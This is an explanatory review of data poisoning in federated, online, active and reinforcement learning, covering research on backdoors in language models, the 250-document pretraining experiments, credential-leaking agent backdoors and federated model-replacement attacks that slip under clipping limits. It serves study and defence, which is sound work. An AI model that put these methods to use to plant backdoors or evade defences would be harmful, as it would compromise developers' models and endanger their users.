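# Data poisoning with few samples in federated, online, active and reinforcement learning

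## What is data poisoning, and what can an outsider reach in each kind of learning?

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters some of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way that suits the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Much of the research since then has dealt with models that a developer trains once on a fixed dataset. Outsiders can influence four other kinds of learning more directly, because they supply part of the training signal while the developer is still building or updating the model. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model. In online learning, a model changes as data arrive. In active learning, people label items chosen based on the model's uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, a program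 learns from rewards.

Spam filtering is an everyday example of where data poisoning can happen. Many mail services let users report a message as "spam" or "not spam", and the filter trains on each report as if its label were correct. A spammer with many accounts can report spam as "not spam", and if enough of these reports go into the next round of training, the filter starts to let similar messages through. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups trying this on Gmail. Each false report is a poisoned sample, meaning a training item (an example, label, reward, rating or completion) that the attacker wrote, altered or caused to be included.

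The spammer could also leave the training alone and reword a message until the existing filter lets it pass. Researchers call this evasion. It happens at test time, after training has finished, and doesn't change the filter. A poisoned filter, by contrast, keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains or repairs it.

### How training moves a model

Most of the models in question consist of a long list of numbers, the parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. For each batch of examples, a program measures how wrong the model's answers are (the loss) and works out which change in the parameters would raise the loss fastest (the gradient). It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

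w_new = w − (learning rate) × (gradient)

Here w stands for the parameters, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

A simple model has one parameter, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. Its loss is the squared error. If w is 2 and the next example has x = 1 and y = 3, the model predicts 2 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves w from 2 to 2.2, which brings the prediction slightly closer to 3. If an attacker changes the label from 3 to −3, the gradient becomes 2 × (2 + 3) × 1 = 10, and the same update rule moves w from 2 to 1. The false label moves w five times as far as the correct label would have, and in the wrong direction.

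The gradient in this example also grows with x, so an attacker who could submit an enormous x could move w almost anywhere. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, rule this out by assuming that the learner forces every arriving example into a fixed range, so their attacker has to do the damage with values that look ordinary.

Some learners do not use gradients. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it with emails that contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Suppose one such word appears in 100 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 10 of 5,000 spam emails. Its raw spam score is about 0.09, and 101 attack emails containing the word raise it to about 0.52. When Nelson and colleagues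 added 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that, in their view, most users would gain nothing by keeping it on.

The attack emails in that experiment were unwanted mail, and the system correctly labelled them as spam, so checking the labels would not have exposed the attack. This makes it a clean-label attack, one in which every poisoned sample carries the label an honest annotator would give it.

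### Where outside input enters

In federated learning, the training data stay with the participants, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard loop. A central server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client takes gradient steps on its own data and returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round from the average.

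In the algorithm printed in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), each client returns an update, which is the change that local training made to the model, and the number of examples used to produce it. An attacker who controls a client can mislabel its data and then train as instructed, or can commit model poisoning by skipping the training and sending an update of their choice. The algorithm as printed also doesn't stop a client from overstating its number of examples to give its update more weight. Malicious clients may be real devices that the attacker has taken over or, as the threat model in *PDLRecover* (2025) allows, fake clients that the attacker has created.

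The server has trouble detecting poisoning because it typically cannot see the clients' data or how they trained, only their updates, as *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) points out. A common defence is robust aggregation, which limits the effect of outliers, for example by taking the median of the updates instead of the usual mean. But to protect privacy, some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that masks each update so that the server learns only the total. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists as a limitation that this protocol cannot enforce that clients' inputs are well formed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) says the masking makes it impossible to screen incoming updates for corruption.

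An online learner has no fixed training set and takes a gradient step on each example as it arrives. An attacker can reach it through the stream of examples, which may consist of emails, clicks, posts or sensor readings. NIST gives the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain on recent sensor data because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later.

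Active learning is meant to reduce labelling, which is expensive when a doctor or lawyer has to do it. The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled items. A model trained on the small set scores everything in the pool. The scoring rule, called the acquisition function, often favours the items the model is least sure about. People label the items with the highest scores, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats.

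Outsiders can add items to the pool, which developers may fill from the web or from users' uploads. An attacker who can only add to the pool doesn't control the labels and can't be sure that the planted items will ever be selected. If the annotators are honest and competent, the attack has to be a clean-label attack. According to NIST, malware detection already works under similar conditions. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or another outside process then determine its label.

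A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action using its policy (its rule for picking actions) and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. Training shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. Observations and rewards both come from outside the agent, whether from a simulator, a sensor or a customer. Reward poisoning means altering the rewards a learner receives during training. Goldblum and colleagues describe it for bandits, the simplest version of the problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. An attacker can make the learner pick an inferior option by changing the payoff after a choice.

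Developers train language models in a similar way, with people's judgements as the source of reward. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. These judgements are called preference data, and they can come from paid raters or from users who click a thumbs-up button. Some systems also generate the answers, called completions, on other people's machines, so the completions come from outside too.

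### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, as the dictionary emails did to SpamBayes. A targeted attack changes its behaviour on chosen inputs only. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who fills spam with the names of competing companies and their products, so that the victim's filter hides the competitors' bids without affecting most other mail. In a backdoor attack, the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. BadNets, which NIST names as the first backdoor poisoning attack (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoor attacker has to both poison the training data and put the trigger into a later input.

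NIST and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) use the term "availability attack" when the aim is general damage and "integrity attack" when the aim is a particular wrong behaviour. Defenders can detect general damage with routine accuracy checks, but these checks miss a good backdoor because it leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. Researchers therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

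Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. NIST uses "white-box" more strictly, for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker of this strict kind, who knows the entire stream in advance, in order, along with any defences. No real outsider knows future data such as next week's emails, so results against this attacker describe a worst case. Wang and Chaudhuri accept that the assumption is strong but argue that secrecy is a poor defence and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's settings.

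Federated learning does not fit neatly into this scheme. The server sends the current model to every client it selects, so a malicious client can usually read the parameters without breaking into anything. It does not see the other clients' data or updates, so *PDLRecover* treats its knowledge as partial.

An attacker may be able to insert new samples, alter existing ones, change their labels or, in federated learning, send any update. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only slightly change a sample's features or flip its label from those who can replace up to n samples with anything. Real attackers often have free control over some parts of the data but not others. The attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose the headers or get the email labelled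 as legitimate. Such restrictions can make an attack harder. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels, though they are more realistic.

The smallest thing an attacker can control varies by setting, as does the chance that anyone will look at it.

| Setting | Unit the attacker controls | What the attacker can put in it | Who normally checks it |
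|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Client | Local data and labels, or any update | The server, which sees updates but not data; under secure aggregation, only their total |
| Online learning | Stream item | An example, sometimes with its label | Automatic filters, if any; people seldom look before the model learns from it |
| Active learning | Pool item | Unlabelled content | A human annotator, but only if the acquisition function selects the item |
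| Reinforcement learning | Time step | An observation or a reward | Usually nobody, step by step |
| Language models trained on feedback | Rating | A judgement of an answer | The developer, through spot checks or comparison between raters |
| Language models trained on feedback | Completion | The text of an answer | An automatic grader or a reward model |

### Counting the poison

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned samples, and the poisoning rate is their share of all training data. The same attack can look small by its rate and large by its count. For example, an attacker who alters 0.05% of an agent's 10 million training time steps has altered 5,000 of them.

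Whether 5,000 changes are a lot depends on how hard each one is to make. For someone who has broken into the simulator, 5,000 may be no more trouble than five, but they are a great deal of work for someone who needs a new account for every rating. Carlini and colleagues, whose result *SAGE* (2026) cites, found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images, just by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to.

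In a small dataset the impression reverses. The 1% that ruined SpamBayes is a hundred times the LAION rate, and it was 101 emails.

The poisoning rate also depends on what one counts. With 204 attack emails, Nelson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the messages. But each attack email held tens of thousands of words, and together they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset, so the poisoning rate by tokens was about 87%. A percentage is also ambiguous in federated learning, where 1% of clients means one client in an experiment with 100 but 10,000 phones in a service with a million.

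A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned samples cannot change a given result. A guarantee against 50 poisoned samples covers 1% of a dataset of 5,000 items, but only 0.0005% of a run of 10 million steps. If an attack needs a fixed number of samples rather than a fixed share, the poisoned share falls towards zero as the dataset grows, while the attacker's work stays the same.

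## Why can a fixed, small number of samples be enough?

Backdoor attacks often don't need more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, because clean data contain almost no examples of the trigger and so do little to correct what the model learns about it. Attacks that make a model worse in general do generally need more, because clean data dilute the poisoned data.

### General damage usually takes a share of the data

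An average is one of the simplest things a program can learn from data. Suppose 999 honest people report numbers that average 0, and one attacker also reports a number. If the program accepts any number, the attacker can move the average anywhere. For example, a report of 1,000,000 moves it to 1,000. If the program first clips every report to the range from −C to C, the attacker can move the average by only C/1,000. With n reports, the limit is about C/n.

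To move the clipped average by a tenth of C, attackers must send a tenth of all the reports, which means 111 attackers alongside 999 honest people, or 111,000 alongside 999,000. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes scales similarly. The filter counts a word at most once per email, so with ten times as much mail, an attacker would need about ten times as many emails to shift a common word's score equally far.

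Kearns and Li proved a more general limit in 1993 for a setting called malicious noise, where the attacker freely chooses each training example with probability η, and the example is honest otherwise (*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, 2022). They showed that no learner can guarantee an error rate of at most ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or higher (restated in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026).

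The formula comes from a case in which two rules could each be the true one and they disagree on a fraction ε of honest inputs. Honest examples from the disputed region arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and the attacker sends examples from the same region with the opposite label at a rate of η. When the two rates are equal, the learner has equal evidence for both rules and can only guess. Solving η = (1 − η)ε gives η = ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9.1% of the data, or 909 examples in 10,000 and about 91,000 in a million.

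This bound gives the amount of poison that defeats every possible learner. An ordinary learner might fail with much less, so measurements are also useful. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the text used to train language models and compared each model with an otherwise identical one trained on clean text. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They also prove that when the loss function is smooth enough, the damage is generally proportional to the square of the rate. In that case, the same number of poisoned samples in a dataset ten times larger does about a hundredth of the damage.

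### Attacks on a single input

An attacker who cares about only one input can leave the average error almost unchanged. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) studies the case where the attacker knows which test input the attack targets and the learner does not. Such attacks can raise the error on the chosen input from, say, 0.01 to 0.5, according to *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022).

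Even so, a fixed number of samples should not be enough in theory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) reports a proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that anything learnable from clean data is still learnable under attack if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Fifty poisoned samples in an ever larger dataset meet that condition.

The proof shows only that some suitable learning algorithm exists, and certified defences are attempts to build one. Developers of neural networks mostly use ordinary gradient training, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that the target input comes from the same source as the clean data. A backdoor attacker violates this assumption by choosing a trigger that clean data almost never contain, so even a very large clean dataset holds little evidence about how the model should treat it.

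### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A logistic regression model adds up weighted features to get the log-odds that an input belongs to a certain class. A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and −3 means about 4.7%.

One of the features is the trigger, which equals 1 if the attacker's pattern is present and 0 otherwise. No clean sample contains the pattern. Every poisoned sample contains it and carries the label of the class that the attacker wants, although its other features add up to −3. The trigger's weight starts at 0. The model trains in a single pass, one sample at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the example assumes that the clean data hold all the other weights in place. Each step changes the trigger's weight as follows:

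change in weight = 0.1 × (label − predicted probability) × trigger feature

For a clean sample the trigger feature is 0, so the weight does not change. The first poisoned sample raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.047) × 1, or about 0.095. Each later one adds slightly less, because the model's prediction is already closer to the false label. After about 40 poisoned steps the weight reaches 3, which cancels the −3, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an input it would otherwise have rejected.

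This calculation doesn't include the number of clean samples, so the attacker needs about 40 poisoned samples whether the model also trains on a thousand clean ones or a billion. Halving the learning rate doubles the count to about 80. Reaching a probability of 90% at the original learning rate takes about 140 poisoned samples.

### When dilution works after all

The example depends on training that takes a step for each sample and never undoes it. Suppose the developer instead trains the same model until it minimises the average loss over all n samples plus a penalty of (λ/2)w² on the trigger weight w. Penalties of this kind, called regularisation, are a common way to keep weights small. If k of the samples are poisoned, they make up only k/n of the average. Training settles where the push from the poisoned samples equals the pull of the penalty:

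(k/n) × (1 − p) = λ × w

Here p is the predicted probability of the attacker's class on a poisoned sample. Even odds require w = 3 and p = 0.5, so k/n must be 6λ. If λ is 0.001, the attacker must poison 0.6% of the data, which is 60 samples in 10,000 but 6,000 in a million. The attack now requires a fixed share of the data, as general damage does.

This can reverse again if the developer sums the losses instead of averaging them and leaves the penalty unchanged, because n then drops out of the equation and a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use a summed loss and prove that a single poisoned sample can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The sample is a vector of very large magnitude in a random direction, and the trigger is a multiple of the same vector.

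This resembles the attacker who reports 1,000,000 to an unclipped average. In the general proof, the sample's length has to grow with the size of the dataset, because a random direction overlaps slightly with the clean data. If the clean data do not vary in that direction, the required length does not depend on the size of the dataset. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues needed much shorter samples than their bound suggests. But they did not study whether a defender would notice the sample, and a learner that forces its inputs into a fixed range could shrink an extreme one.

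### The 250-document experiments

Large language models differ from both toy cases. They train mostly in small steps, often on each document only once, but their parameters are shared among everything they learn. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how dilution works in practice, using the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining at the time. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text.

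The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest one saw 260 billion tokens. To separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size, the team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

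The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it rises sharply when a model starts writing nonsense. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

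The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also appeared after models of different sizes had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

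In a second set of experiments, the poisoned samples taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps of 1,024 samples each, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned samples per run. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

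The arrangement of the samples had a smaller effect. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. When batches contained only poisoned samples, a high success rate took four batches, or about 4,100 samples. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this. The worked example does not predict the effect, because with plain gradient steps ten poisoned samples have about the same total influence whether they share a batch or not. However, many optimisers used for language models rescale their steps, which could cancel some of the extra influence of a batch with many poisoned samples.

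Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. They also tested the language-switching backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples), the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples.

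As in the worked example, the learning rate mattered a great deal. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 samples, lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one training recipe.

The experiments have other limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. The attacker's documents were certain to be in the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past filters and the developer's choice of sources. The pretraining runs stopped at 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same in much larger models.

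### How the count changes with the behaviour

Earlier backdoor attacks typically used tens of poisoned samples, according to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025). More complicated behaviours seem to need more samples. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained a software agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker while doing its normal work, once the system date reached a chosen year. They assumed that the attacker publishes the model and controls all of its fine-tuning.

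One experiment varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome. This supports the idea that the count matters more than the share, although the clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, a much narrower range than in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, with success rates from 23% to 99.7% across four seeds on the same data mix.

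Clean data helped this attacker. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often leaked credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Of the 36 backdoored models with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 leaked credentials on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the other 27.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data made the poison work better. The experiment used 600 poisoned examples to teach a model a persona, then tested for it with the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples, two small models showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples, the rates rose to 71.9% and 77.3%. In a related test with 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, only clean data of the same kind as the poison had this effect, and the persona was almost absent with general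 instruction data. Clean examples may help a model learn when a behaviour applies as well as when it does not. These results mean that a defender cannot assume more clean data always reduces risk.

There is also some theory for why diluting the poison with clean data weakens an attack less on neural networks than on simpler models. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very small model that has fully minimised its average loss. As the poisoned share shrinks, the trigger has to be stronger, meaning that it must move an input further from its normal values. Cutting the share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

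Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough, but it does not fully explain that finding. By their formula, an attacker with a fixed number of samples would need a trigger ten times as strong if the dataset grew 10,000-fold, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every dataset size.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

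Nothing in the worked example lowers the trigger's weight, but in a real network, clean data keep changing the parameters that the backdoor depends on. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear rule. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned samples came first, training on about 100,000 clean samples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

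Pretrained models normally go through several more training stages before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from preference data, and many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. An attacker who has only planted documents on the web needs the backdoor to survive all these stages.

Souly and colleagues tried a simplified version of the first stage by training the backdoored models on examples in which a user writes in German and the model answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 removed the backdoor from Pythia almost completely. But these examples taught the model the opposite of the backdoored behaviour. Ordinary safety training also trains against answering harmful requests, but a developer has little reason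 to train against a behaviour nobody has thought of. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) fits this distinction. Backdoors that produced gibberish lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that a malicious supplier had already backdoored. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning left it at about that level.

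Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining poison most directly, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear naturally in a user's request. In another, it was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it.

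With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path. The rate for a single attempt is lower. The 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. It increased with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string instead of the file path, it reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

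The wording of the poison also mattered. The successful documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Documents that showed the behaviour in a conversation had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a habitual response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

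These results show that a backdoor can survive a full training pipeline, but not that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough. The 0.1% rate in this experiment is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the final agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the same setup at 0.1%. The 2,500-document test used the weaker, rare-string trigger and a single training run. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a lasting backdoor stays constant as the dataset grows.

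## How few malicious clients can change a federated model?

One malicious client, selected for a single round, can plant a backdoor if the server averages updates without limiting their size. If the server limits their size, the attacker usually needs to control a sizeable share of the clients in a round. A smaller share can also work over enough rounds if honest clients' updates do little to undo the backdoor. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how dangerous these attacks are in practice, partly because they tested different kinds.

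### Why a client has more power than a sample

A malicious client runs the training on its own data, whereas someone who plants a poisoned sample in an ordinary dataset cannot control how the developer trains on it. The client can change the loss function, the learning rate and the number of passes over its data, according to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey by Raj, Gupta and colleagues. It can also test a backdoor on its copy of the shared model before sending anything.

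An unusual update is also weak evidence of an attack. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that the purpose of federated learning is to learn from people whose data differ, so the server has to accept some updates that diverge widely from the rest.

The attacker's main obstacle is averaging. Suppose a client trains on mislabelled data and returns its update as instructed. If the server averages that update with 99 honest ones, only a hundredth of the change reaches the shared model. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with one client in one round, they failed to plant a backdoor in the shared model.

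### Model replacement

Their answer was to make the update larger before sending it. Suppose the server receives m updates, u₁ to uₘ, and gives them equal weight. It changes the current model G as follows, where s is the server's own learning rate:

new model = G + (s/m) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

The attacker wants the new model to be X, a version of G that it has trained to contain a backdoor. Late in training, honest updates are small and mostly cancel each other out, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker's update u then has to satisfy (s/m) × u = X − G, which gives:

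u = (m/s) × (X − G)

With 100 updates and a server learning rate of 1, the attacker multiplies the difference between the target model X and the current model G by 100. In a model with a single parameter, if G is 2 and X is 5, the malicious client sends 100 × (5 − 2) = 300. The server divides by 100, adds the resulting 3 to the current value and gets 5. The same calculation works for every parameter of a large model at once. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this method model replacement.

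If the server weights clients in proportion to their data, the factor m/s becomes the total number of examples in the round divided by the product of s and the client's own number of examples. A client that overstates its data therefore needs less scaling. The attacker doesn't need the exact factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a factor below the correct one still gave high backdoor accuracy, and that a factor well above it did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know m and s can raise the factor a little each round and check the result.

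They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the server chose 10 clients per round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall. In the second, about 80,000 Reddit users served as clients for a model that predicts the next word, and the server chose 100 per round. The backdoor made the model complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word the attacker chose. The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

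Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single malicious client, participating in one round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. In the striped-wall attack, the client trained on nine poisoned images mixed with 640 ordinary ones, and this backdoor worked better than the green-car one, which used 27 poisoned images. The test was narrow, however, because the researchers measured success only on rotated and cropped copies of three other images.

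An attacker who controls several clients has more chances to change the model. In the word-prediction task, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 (0.01%) were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Attacks that poisoned only the clients' data needed far more clients. The paper gives this number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in its results.

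### What clipping does

Model replacement depends on very large updates, so the obvious defence is to limit their size. In norm clipping, the server picks a maximum length C and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction.

In the one-parameter example, if C is 1, the server cuts the malicious update from 300 to 1. After averaging over 100 clients, the parameter moves from 2 to 2.01 instead of 5. The attacker would need about 300 such updates to reach 5, assuming honest clients never push the parameter back. In general, one client can now move the model by at most s × C/m per round. As in the earlier averaging example, the attacker's influence now depends on their share of the total.

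Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise added to the average, using 1,000 clients per round. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round, or 50 clients instead of one. Tighter limits and stronger noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Clipping gives less protection against backdoors that require smaller changes to the parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Changing "is" to the rarer word "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, whereas changing "delicious" to the rare word "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An attacker who can choose an unusual trigger and a common response can therefore stay under the clipping limit more easily.

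### The dispute over realistic attacks

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) questioned how well model replacement works under more realistic conditions. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as one client with about 100 images. The server chose 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold some of these 7s with correct labels.

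The attack worked much better with 3.3% malicious clients (about 112 people, or one per round on average) than with 0.33% (about 11 people, or one every ten rounds). Clipping, which limits the length of each update, weakened it further. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped an attacker who appeared in every round, with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model helped. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and trained to stay within it, which makes the result stronger. They said that better attacks under the same limit might exist.

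Clipping did less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated this kind of test and found that backdoor accuracy remained between 60% and 70% on three Reddit tasks and at about 43% on a set of labelled tweets. It used clipping limits of 10 and 15, so the difference may come from the choice of limit as well as the type of data.

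Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* with "edge-case" backdoors, which instead change the model's answer on inputs that are natural but so rare that few or no honest clients have examples of them. In one task, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and in another, it labelled positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. No honest client's training directly corrects such an error, much as no clean sample corrected the trigger's weight in the previous section's worked example.

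Wang and colleagues tested backdoors on five tasks, in simulations ranging from 200 clients (10 per round) to 80,000 (100 per round). They report that the backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. In the smallest simulation, 0.5% is one client, and in the largest it is 400.

They compared attackers with different powers. The weakest could only replace its local data and had to train as instructed. Its attack worked best with a mixture of rare and ordinary examples, and was weak with too few rare examples or with only rare ones. A stronger attacker could run its own training program. Every few steps, this program pulled the parameters back to within a fixed distance of the shared model, so that the final update was small enough to pass the server's limit. The strongest attacker also scaled up its update as far as the limit allowed.

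In the tests against defences, an attacker appeared once every ten rounds. The attackers who used their own training program got past clipping and all four other defences tested, if they carefully tuned the length of their updates. Even the attacker who could only change data got past clipping. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attacker can plant the backdoor a little at a time over many rounds.

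Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect short updates to be enough. They prove that, under certain conditions, a network vulnerable to adversarial examples also has a backdoored version whose parameters differ only slightly from its own. Many neural networks have this weakness, which lets an attacker make a finished model err by changing its inputs slightly. The upper limit on the difference in parameters grows with the square root of the number of inputs the backdoor has to cover, so a backdoor for a few rare inputs may need only a small change. The proof doesn't show that a malicious client can move the shared model to the backdoored version through averaging.

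The attack became less effective on all five tasks when honest clients also held some of the rare inputs with correct labels, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. This explains much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, who gave honest clients correct examples and found that clipping worked. Later attacks have also tried to keep updates short. In *FTA*, a 2023 paper on backdoors with flexible triggers, clipping undermined earlier attacks on three image datasets but had less effect on the new attack. *DOPA* (2025) develops a backdoor for a single client that has to get past clipping.

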